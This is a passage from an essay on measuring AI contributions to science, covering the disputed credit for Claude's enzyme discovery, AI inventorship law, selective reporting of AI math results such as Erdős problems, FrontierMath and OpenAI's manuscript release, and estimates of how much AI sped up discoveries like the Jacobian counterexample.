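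Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts and that the company's biologists can't see them. Mestre accepts that he can't prove Anthropic took his work. He told CNN that he finds another explanation more plausible, in an article republished by Scripps News as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He thinks the search probably involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

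Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin supports that suspicion. He points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author used to work for Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. He calls the agents "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gives the agents more credit, because they received a broad direction and had to judge for themselves what was interesting.

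The biologists' knowledge could have entered the search through the prompt and the five examples, although Finkelstein's point doesn't show that the biologists directed the search. If one of the examples was a close relative of the jumbotron enzymes, the agents started near the answer and had much less to work out themselves than if all five were distant relatives.

Mestre could be right that he saw the repeats first even if Claude found them independently. An unpublished dissertation isn't public knowledge, so Anthropic's report could still be the first public description. *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (Recul, 2026) reasonably points out that outsiders can't yet compare the two bodies of evidence.

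The best evidence for Anthropic's side comes from the agents' transcripts. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that Claude recognised the repeats by reading the DNA directly. They link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This explains well how an agent could spot the repeats once it was looking at the right stretch of DNA.

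But Mestre doubts that the agents could have found such rare systems so quickly. The most useful part of the log for testing his doubt is the step just before "spectacular", when one agent sent another to that piece of DNA. If the log shows an ordinary reason for that choice, such as a group of enzymes that fitted no known family, Mestre's suspicion becomes much weaker. If it shows no reason, examining the prompt and the training data becomes more important. An independent reviewer could search the training data for "jumbotron" and for unpublished passages from Mestre's drafts.

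### What patent law can tell us

Patent offices also have to decide who gets credit, because a patent names its inventor. In the United States, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention. According to R&D World, the Patent Office defines conception as forming a "definite and permanent idea" in the inventor's mind. Someone who only builds or tests another person's idea isn't an inventor.

In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents on a food container with a fractal surface and a flashing emergency light. He named his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor and argued that naming himself would be a false statement. The Patent Office rejected the applications. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) a federal appeals court agreed, because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the court took to mean a human being. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case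 in April 2023. It has since also declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a similar case about copyright in a work that an AI made without a human author.

People can still patent inventions they made with AI. In February 2024 the Patent Office told them to use a test for joint inventors, which requires each person to have made a significant contribution. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025. The new guidance treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and requires only that a person conceived the invention in the usual sense. The test for joint inventors now applies only when several people worked on an invention.

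These rules decide who can own a patent, but we can't use them to tell whether a machine had the idea. An American patent can name only people as inventors, and an invention conceived only by a machine has no lawful inventor. A patent would therefore look the same whether the people it names had the idea or took it from a machine without saying so.

Other countries' decisions aren't much better as evidence. South Africa granted Thaler's patent with DABUS as the inventor, but didn't examine the substance of the application. Germany's Federal Patent Court accepted a form that names Thaler as the inventor who "prompted" DABUS. Thaler says nobody asked him whether this was accurate, and that DABUS doesn't work by prompting. Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court indicated in June 2025 that the inventor can be a person who supplied training data, influenced the AI's processing and recognised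 the output as patentable, so the named inventor might not have had the idea.

A project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks shows how hard it is to divide the credit in practice. GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 protein-making experiments, which a robotic laboratory carried out, and the resulting recipe cut costs by 40 per cent compared with the previous benchmark. Ginkgo's staff improved the quality of the reagents and decided when to show GPT-5 the preprint that described the benchmark. GPT-5 proposed the cost-saving reagent swap that turned out to be central before it saw the preprint. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory set the benchmark, called the final recipe "broadly similar" to his own. Nobody had to say who conceived what, because nobody applied for a patent. The timing is useful evidence that GPT-5 didn't copy the swap from that preprint, and it would remain so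 even if the law changed.

### Tests by removal

Logs can show who had an idea first, but not whether anyone else would have had it an hour later. To find that out, researchers can repeat the work once without the expert and once without the system.

Suppose an expert and an AI system together solve 60 per cent of a set of problems. Each solves 10 per cent alone, and without either of them nothing gets solved. Removing either one from the pair lowers the success rate by 50 percentage points. If we treat those losses as their contributions, they add up to 100 points, although the pair solved only 60 per cent. The sum is too large because most of the successes needed both, and it counts those successes twice.

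We can force a split by averaging what the expert and the system each add over the two orders in which they could join. The expert adds 10 points by joining first and 50 by joining second, which averages to 30, and the same is true of the system. A payment scheme might need a rule like this. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, want markets that pay people and agents for their contributions to shared research. But the original success rates are more useful for finding out what the machine can do, because the equal split hides how little either partner achieves alone.

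The zeta result comes close to a test of the same system without the expert, because Sumner supplied no mathematics. A better test would use many open problems. For each one, a number theorist would guide some runs, and a program that only sends "keep going" would guide the others. To measure the scaffold's contribution, researchers could also run the model without subagents but with the same total number of tokens.

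To test the enzyme claim, someone with no biology training could write the prompt and choose the five examples at random. If fresh agents still found the repeats, Finkelstein's point about the authors' expertise would be much weaker. Repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his drafts would test for a leak. As with the Einstein test, though, a failure might only mean that the model was weak.

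An AI agent working without an expert still uses the knowledge that experts have built into its tools. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic included two new targets so that Claude couldn't rely on successful designs in its training data or online. It also gave Claude up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips to run specialised design software. The new targets help rule out a copied answer, but specialists had already put a lot of knowledge into the software.

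It's also getting harder to find an expert who works without the system. Mestre says he "completely switched" his way of doing science after he started using Claude, so his group's four years of research may not be a purely human comparison for the 21 hours of automated search by Anthropic's agents. He found the enzymes before Claude existed, but the work on the repeats seems to have come later. We'd need his transcripts to know how much Claude contributed to that work.

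When nobody can rerun the work, another option is to estimate what a person added beyond a model's default output. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, do this for written documents. They compare a document with one that a language model writes from the task description alone, in five steps:

1. A model extracts separate pieces of content from both documents, such as individual claims.
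2. It rebuilds each document from those pieces, so that differences in writing style matter less.
3. It measures how surprising each rebuilt version is, using the average probability that it gives to each successive token when it knows only the task.
4. A statistical test checks whether the original document's versions are more surprising than the default document's.
5. If they are, the procedure removes some of the content and tries again.

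The score is 1 − i/K, where i/K is the fraction of the content left when the difference from the default disappears. A review with ten claims scores 0.7 if the procedure stops when three are left. A review that matches the default from the start scores zero, even if a person typed every word.

This is a sensible way to detect when a reviewer had her own criticisms and only asked a model to write them up. But it would fail badly on the zeta result. Claude's proof would look very surprising next to an ordinary answer to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis", so the method could credit Sumner with a difference that came from a day and a half of work by subagents. For agent systems, the default has to be what the same system produces with the same tools and computing time.

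Sharma and colleagues also describe a measure by Xie and colleagues that uses the actual prompt. It calculates how much less surprising the output becomes when the model is given the prompt, as a fraction of the output's total surprise. Sumner's encouragement would probably score close to zero, which seems right. But a mathematician who wrote only "try class field towers" might also get a low score, because four words can't make a long proof much easier to predict. If those four words were the missing idea, they would deserve a large share of the credit. Running the system many times with the hint and many times without it would show whether they were.

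## Count the failed attempts as well as the successes

A system can deserve full credit for a proof and still fail at nearly everything else it tries. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on long-standing open problems, which an internal version of GPT-6 Astra had found for less than $2,000 each. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't mentioned how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If the model tried 20 problems, it solved half of them at up to $4,000 per solution, but if it tried 1,000, it solved 1 per cent at up to $200,000 per solution.

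Terence Tao complained in a lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that "successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) quote him in *FrontierMath Erdős* and add that an announced solution is a numerator without a denominator. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) restates the claim that AI can do research as a template in which some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, can accomplish some tasks with some success rate. A list of solved problems specifies the tasks but not the expense or the success rate.

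The list is even less informative if someone chose the problems after seeing the results. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving any given problem on a list of 1,000 will solve about ten. If only those ten are reported, they look like a perfect record, but if the model tried them again, it would have a 90 per cent chance of solving none. Repeated runs can mislead in a similar way. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1 per cent, a hundred runs at one problem have a 63 per cent chance of producing a solution.

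### Google DeepMind's 700 problems

Google DeepMind's test of Gemini on 700 conjectures from Thomas Bloom's list is a useful example because its researchers published how many answers survived each stage. Aletheia, the Gemini-based agent, tried every conjecture, and its built-in reviewer rejected most of the answers. Mathematicians then graded the rest.

| Stage | Number left | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
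| Conjectures tried | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that passed the AI reviewer | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that mathematicians found technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| New solutions that the system found by itself | 4 | 0.6% |

Mathematicians could clearly grade 200 of the 212 answers left after the AI review, and 137 of those were fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were correct only under a reading of the question that missed its point. The headline "AI correctly answers 63 open problems" would have been defensible but very misleading, because only 13 answers were correct for the question as intended.

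The success rate also depends on whether we count statements or problems. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a later run by Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which an agent tried all 353 statements of Erdős problems that people had written in Lean by then. It resolved nine statements, or 2.5 per cent. But some problems had several statements. The nine came from seven problems, and the agent unambiguously settled only four of those.

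### First Proof

The organisers of First Proof, the February challenge in which Aletheia did best, wanted to avoid forgotten solutions like the nine that Aletheia found among Bloom's problems. They took the questions from their own research and, as *First Proof* (2026) explains, posted encrypted answers online in advance. Entrants had a week, and the mathematical ideas had to come from the AI.

This fixed the list of problems, but *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports that the organisers neither enforced rules for how people worked nor graded the answers. When the organisers tried publicly available models themselves, they got confident proofs of all ten statements, but only two were correct, and one of those closely resembled an existing proof.

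OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) at least includes attempts at all ten problems, even the failed ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought six were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, Pachocki called the entry a "side-sprint" and conceded that its methodology "leaves a lot to be desired". Specialists also disagreed about one of Aletheia's six.

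One weakness was that OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model try again, according to the company's account, which siliconreckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes. Such a suggestion can help even if it contains no mathematics. If people make it only when they think an answer is wrong, it gives the model information it didn't have.

For the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three scaffolds from academic teams (one at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, one at UCLA and one at Princeton) on ten new problems. Thirty experts reviewed the 39 answers double-blind, with two or three referees for each, and judged the writing and citations as well as the mathematics. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reports that on one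 problem the AI used a strategy that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

Seven out of ten is the combined record of four systems. The total could have been seven even if each system had solved only four problems. With only ten problems, even a single system's score of seven would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. The organisers planned another official round for the autumn.

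Each of First Proof's questions had a fairly short answer that somebody had already found. That makes failures easy to interpret, but a high score doesn't show how often a system can solve problems that nobody has managed to solve.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom used to criticise people for treating his list as a benchmark. Its problems vary hugely in difficulty, and many of the ones AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to familiar techniques. In August 2026 he worked with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, on a more demanding test. From the 652 problems still open, he picked the 65 he considered hardest and most interesting, which yielded 68 conjectures. If a person had solved any of them, the solution would have merited a paper in a high-level journal.

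Each conjecture is stated in Lean, and a model has to prove either the statement or its negation. Every model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time, no internet access and no human guidance. An independent program accepts a proof only if it proves the exact official statement without extra assumptions.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra disproved a conjecture about infinite graphs (problem 74) and proved one about the prime numbers that divide sums of pairs (problem 126).

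Two out of 68 is 2.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 10 per cent. Two or more successes would be very unlikely if the true rate were below 0.4 per cent, as would two or fewer if it were above 10 per cent. The interval assumes that the conjectures are a random sample of similar problems, but Bloom picked them by taste, and seven are about one of his favourite subjects, Sidon sets (sets in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum). *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on conjectures sampled at random from a large collection. A random sample gives a fairer estimate for the whole collection, though it may contain many conjectures that few people care about.

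The scores alone don't prove that Astra was better than the other models, because a score of zero out of 68 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent. Repeated attempts are more convincing. Epoch ran Astra on many of the problems again, with larger budgets and different settings. Astra solved problem 74 in six attempts out of six and problem 126 in four out of four, so those successes weren't lucky. It also solved three more problems at least once:

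| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

This table shows how much choosing problems after seeing the results can change the success rate. On these five problems, Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts, or 70 per cent. But Epoch also counted 172 completed attempts at 56 other problems, and all of them failed. Including those attempts lowers the success rate to about 7 per cent.

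Counting the failures changes the cost even more. If you count only the cheapest success for each problem, Astra solved five important problems for an average of $317. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solution, about 140 times as much. Epoch estimates that the scored run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 for each of its two solutions, so the attempts outside that run added three solutions at more than $60,000 each.

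Even the scored run had a budgeting error. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. Failed attempts that should have stopped at $300 used $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1. At those prices, the run must have cost about $37,000, or about $12,000 for each of its three solutions. The correction is imperfect because Astra paced its work according to the wrong budget, but publishing the mistake lets readers work out the cost per solution.

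Problem 1 is the best known of the five, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". He asked for sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Powers of two work. The set 1, 2, 4 and 8 gives sixteen different sums, counting the empty set as zero. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also gives sixteen, and its largest member is only 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as you like, if n is large enough.

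The benchmark probably understates what the models can do in ordinary mathematics, because they have to write everything in Lean. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of prose, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the prose version could cite. A model with a $300 budget might find a correct argument and run out of money before formalising it.

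The 3 per cent figure went out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, 12 more than in the September attempts. Bloom had fixed the list of conjectures before anyone found these solutions, so nobody can have chosen them to make a model look good. But the count includes solutions by anyone, with any budget and any number of tries, so it can't be compared with Astra's score. Many of the solutions came from one release by OpenAI.

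### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that the manuscripts form 372 "families", and that a family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. So 372 is the better estimate of the number of separate results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives a lower count because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication.

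This time OpenAI did disclose how many problems it had posed. There were roughly 4,000, and it published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 gives 9.3 per cent, but this isn't a proper success rate. A family needn't correspond to exactly one problem, some results are only partial solutions, and OpenAI may have left out correct answers it considered minor.

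Some of the published answers may also be wrong. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, a computer has checked about 156 results, or 3.9 per cent of the problems posed. This is a more cautious estimate than 9.3 per cent, but it still depends on each Lean statement matching the original question.

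Neither percentage means much without the list of problems. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they seemed too specialised or too contrary to expert opinion for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model may have favoured questions it could answer, which would raise its success rate without making it any better at problems that people had struggled with.

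Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The exceptions it named were a result about the zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. If this is accurate, the model needed very little human steering. But a company could send the same prompt a hundred times, publish the one answer that worked, and still say truthfully that the paper came from a single prompt. OpenAI didn't release the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat such claims as "unverified" until others can use the model to replicate the results.

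The computing power used is unclear for the same reason. OpenAI said that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but that average covers only the published results. If each of the 4,000 problems took that much, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per family.

The three withdrawn manuscripts shared a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised another 14, repairing proofs and correcting claims. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Scientific American credits outside experts with finding the sign error. Melissa Lee of Monash University later wrote that some of the corrected papers had contained flaws that invalidated their conclusions.

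People haven't checked all 722, so three withdrawals don't establish a low error rate. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 number theory manuscripts, thought seven were relevant, and found only one with formal verification. Whether the share is one in seven or one in 30, it is well below 42 per cent, so the rate of formal verification probably varies a lot between fields. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks that some of the proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

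### What a claim should publish

OpenAI set up an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, to advise AI companies on such releases. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group wants companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind each result. To judge a success rate, outsiders need four more things:

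1. **A list of problems fixed beforehand.** The company can publish the list before the first run. If it wants to keep the problems secret, it can publish an encrypted copy, as First Proof did with its answers.
2. **The budget for each attempt.** This should include the limits on money and time and the number of tokens used, so that others can recalculate the cost if prices change or someone makes a mistake like the one with Astra's.
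3. **Every attempt.** Failed and abandoned runs count too. If a computer crashes halfway, it's reasonable to exclude that run, provided the rule for doing so was in place before anyone saw the results.
4. **A stopping rule.** Suppose a model solves 5 per cent of problems and its developers stop as soon as it solves one. There is a 23 per cent chance that this happens within the first five problems, and they can then report a success rate of at least 20 per cent without hiding a single failure.

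OpenAI could still supply much of this. Sutherland has asked it to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. With the full list and the number of attempts at each problem, mathematicians could judge how hard the problems were and whether OpenAI had left out easy ones. The unsolved problems could also be used to test the next model.

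## Estimate what would have happened without AI

Suppose an AI system solves most of the problems it tries, but people would have solved all of them within a month without it. The system would have a high success rate but would have contributed very little. We can measure its contribution by estimating how much earlier each result came. If the system reached a result on date A and people would have reached it without AI on date H, the system brought the result forward by H − A.

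Nobody can observe H, so any figure for it is an estimate. The median is usually more useful than the mean, because a 1 per cent chance that people would never have found the result makes the mean infinite but barely changes the median.

The estimate also depends on which AI systems are removed. Removing only the faster of the two companies' systems would have delayed the complexity result by five hours, but removing all AI might have delayed it by decades. The second comparison is the relevant one for deciding whether AI has sped up discovery.

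How much sooner a result arrives because of AI is a separate question from how much credit the AI deserves. If an AI does all the work on a proof that people would have finished next month, it deserves full credit, but the proof arrives only a month early. GPT-5 did none of the mathematics when it found ten published solutions that Thomas Bloom had missed, but Bloom might not have come across some of those papers for decades.

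### A first estimate from Ben Green's list

The simplest way to estimate H is to look at how quickly people solved similar problems before AI systems helped. Since 2018, the mathematician Ben Green has circulated a list of 100 open problems, mostly in number theory and combinatorics. *How much has discovery accelerated?* divides the list into 101 rows and gives dates for 13 resolutions from 2019 to 2025.

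People solved just under two problems a year. On average about 95 were open at any time, so about 2 per cent of the open problems were solved each year. If all the problems were equally hard and the rate stayed the same, the mean wait for any one of them would be 1/0.02, or 50 years. The median would be about 34 years, and the chance of a solution within ten years would be 18 per cent. With only thirteen solutions to count, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1 to 3.4 per cent, which would put the mean wait between 30 and 95 years.

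In 2026 Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro resolved Problem 44 on the list, and OpenAI's Astra resolved half of Problem 100. AI probably brought each result forward by less than our first guess of about 50 years, because the problems aren't equally hard and AI is unlikely to have started with the hardest.

Suppose a list has 100 problems, and each year people have an 8 per cent chance of solving each of the 20 easy ones and a 0.5 per cent chance of solving each of the 80 hard ones. They would solve about two a year, as on Green's list, but the mean wait would be 12.5 years for an easy problem and 200 years for a hard one. If AI solves only easy problems, it brings their solutions forward by 12.5 years on average. If AI has the same strengths as people, about four in five of its first successes will be easy problems, and the median wait for the problems it solves would have been about 12 years. The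 mean would have been 50 years, because the few hard problems would have had much longer waits.

There are some reasons to expect a longer wait. People tend to solve the easy problems first, so the ones left in 2026 are probably harder on average than those on the original list. AI systems may also be good at things people are bad at, such as very long calculations. And an easy problem can go unsolved for a long time because nobody is working on it. Many of the Erdős problems that AI has solved seem to be like this.

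### Evidence that narrows the estimate

To improve on the first guess, we need to know how much work people were putting into the problem. Suppose they have spent N person-years on it without success. If every constant success rate seemed equally likely before they began, the chance that they also fail in the next n person-years is N/(N + n).

For example, if 50 people have worked on a problem for 20 years without solving it, that is 1,000 person-years of failed work. Their chance of solving it in the next year is 1 − 1,000/1,050, or about 5 per cent. If a new idea brings the number of people working on it that year to 500, the chance rises to 33 per cent. A large number of people working on a problem therefore suggests that a solution was near only if their effort is large compared with the effort that has already failed.

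Recent partial progress usually means a shorter wait for a solution, and past cases can show how much shorter. Suppose a historian finds 20 problems that had reached a similar stage, and people solved eight of them within two years. That is a rate of about 23 per cent a year and a mean wait of about four years instead of 50. Terence Tao wrote that experts had thought the method behind the Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force might work, so people were probably closer to that result than you would guess from the problem's age.

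Simultaneous human results are better evidence still. If a group working independently and without AI posts its own proof a week after the AI's, the AI brought the result forward by at most a week. Independence matters because rivals who hear that a solution exists may work faster or know which answer to look for. A draft written before the announcement avoids this problem, which is why a rival human draft on the Riemann Hypothesis matters.

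If Mario Rodríguez Mestre's group, which also used Claude, already knew about the DNA repeats in the enzyme case, Anthropic's agents sped up the publication but not the discovery. The time saved would be however long the group would have taken to publish.

Researchers can also repeat the search with weaker tools. If an ordinary program with no language model finds the answer in an afternoon, people could have found it years ago, though perhaps no one would have tried. If an older language model, trained before the answer became public, finds it with the same prompt and budget, the newest model made little difference.

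### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map sends different points near it to different places. The Jacobian conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first one. That would mean the first map never sends two different points to the same place, however far apart they are.

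Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional case of the conjecture in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller extended it to any number of dimensions in 1939. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* reports that many people, including the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, claimed proofs that all contained errors.

On 19 July 2026, during the World Cup final, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable 5. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, Alpöge credits Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago with suggesting the problem. The map turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

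- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. At the second point, for example, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Checking the determinant takes longer but needs only routine calculus. By the next morning somebody had checked the result in Lean, a proof checker. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also verifies it in Isabelle, another proof checker.

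We can use the formula above to estimate how much longer people would have taken without AI. If they had put in the same effort every year since 1939, the conjecture would have a 90 per cent chance of staying open for another ten years, and the median wait would be another 87 years. Effort has probably grown, since there are more mathematicians now and they have computers. If half of all the work was done in the past 20 years, and work continued at that pace, the median wait would be 40 years.

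The best argument that the wait would have been shorter without AI is that the counterexample is so simple. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, reaches essentially the same map without AI.

He started from the fact that if a polynomial map can be undone, none of its polynomials can be factored. Undoing the map turns each of them back into a single variable such as x, which isn't a product of two non-constant polynomials. So a map with a constant determinant would be a counterexample if one of its polynomials could be factored. He chose x + x²y + x³z, which equals x(1 + xy + x²z), and looked for two other polynomials in which z appears only to the first power.

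The determinant then has a part with z², a part with z and a part without z. The first two must be zero, and the third must be a non-zero constant. Van den Essen made the simplest choice he could at each step until only one unknown, λ, was left. It had to satisfy 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, so λ = −2/3, which gives a counterexample.

So a mathematician could have found the counterexample decades ago. But van den Essen already had the answer, and he took the idea of using a polynomial that factors from Alpöge's map. He hadn't found this route in the 41 years before that. The speed of other people's follow-up work is also weak evidence, because they already knew that the conjecture was false. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) notes that Gallagher had an infinite family of counterexamples the next day and that Speyer had a geometric explanation by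 23 July.

The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was less impressed by the discovery. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes him as saying that there are a lot of polynomials, which are hard for people to check but not for machines. If he meant that a machine could try them all, Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives a good reason to doubt it. Three polynomials of degree seven in three variables have 360 coefficients in total. These would have to satisfy about 1,300 equations for the determinant to be constant, so a blind search would be very unlikely to succeed.

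Tao also explains that the map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, which is why the map sends three points to the same place. Somebody studying this kind of multiplication for another reason might have found the counterexample by chance, but there is little sign that anyone was about to.

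A few decades is therefore a reasonable estimate of the wait without AI, though it could be much too long or much too short. Without Claude but with other companies' systems, the wait would probably have been much shorter, since OpenAI released hundreds of results from its unreleased model less than three months later.

### Google's Co-Scientist and the bacteria

In early 2025 many headlines credited an AI system with a similar saving on a problem that people had already solved. Slashdot's *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* (2025) is typical.

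The question was how the same cf-PICIs had reached so many species of bacteria. Cf-PICIs are stretches of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell, but to enter a new cell it needs a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Researchers at Imperial College London showed in experiments that the shells can use tails from phages that infect unrelated species, a finding that He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) later published.

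Before publishing their finding, the team put the question to Co-Scientist. They chose a question they had already answered because a new answer might take years to test, according to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. Two days later the system returned several hypotheses, and the top one matched their finding. BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reports that nobody on the team had shared it.

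Since H came before A, Co-Scientist didn't bring this discovery forward. The test can still help estimate how much time the system might have saved if the team had asked it earlier. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) describes a question that took years to resolve by experiment. Co-Scientist could have saved the time the team spent on wrong hypotheses, but ten years is much too high an estimate, partly because somebody would still have had to test the right one.

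Part of the answer was also already in print. According to a New Scientist article quoted in a Slashdot comment, the team had published a paper in 2023 on how these elements steal phage tails, and Co-Scientist had been given that paper. The researchers then thought a cf-PICI could only take tails from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that it can also take tails floating outside the cell. The article suggested that Co-Scientist may have reached the right answer because it overlooked the apparent limit that had held the researchers back.

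José Penadés, one of the team's leaders, agreed that everything was already published "but in different bits", and said the system had put the bits together. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), including Penadés, maintain in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that the system had "only minimal background information" and reached the hypothesis independently.

The objection weakens the claim that Co-Scientist's answer was original more than the claim that the system is useful, because the researchers had written the 2023 paper themselves and still needed time to get past it. But if Co-Scientist needed that paper, it couldn't have given its answer before 2023, and the team had its own answer by early 2025. Co-Scientist could therefore have saved them at most about two years, and less if experiments took up much of that time. Google could test whether the system needed the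 paper by running the same model on the same question many times and including the paper in only half of the runs.

### Randomised trials

Both estimates depend heavily on judgement about a single event. A randomised trial would provide a comparison group. None of the discoveries described so far came from such a trial, but designing one isn't hard.

One option is to randomise the problems:

1. Experts choose 200 open problems and match them in pairs by field, age and apparent difficulty.
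2. For each pair, a coin toss decides which problem AI systems may work on. The organisers withhold the other from AI.
3. People can work on all 200, and the organisers record when anyone solves one.

Suppose people alone solve 2 per cent of the open problems each year, while people and AI together solve 10 per cent. After three years we'd expect about six solutions among the problems withheld from AI and 27 among the others. That would be strong evidence that AI had made a difference. If both rates lasted, AI would cut the mean wait from 50 years to ten. We still couldn't tell from the trial when people alone would have solved any particular problem, because about 94 of the withheld ones would be unsolved.

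Keeping AI away from the withheld problems would be hard, since anyone can type a published conjecture into a chatbot. The organisers could use unpublished questions, as First Proof did, and give them only to people who agree to the rules. But then few people would be working on each question, so the trial would overestimate how long a well-known problem takes to solve without AI. Ideas can also spread from one group of problems to the other. The unit distance proof led to related techniques that helped disprove the sum-product conjecture. If the first problem had been open to AI and the second withheld, the trial would have counted the disproof as a success without AI, even though AI had contributed a lot to it.

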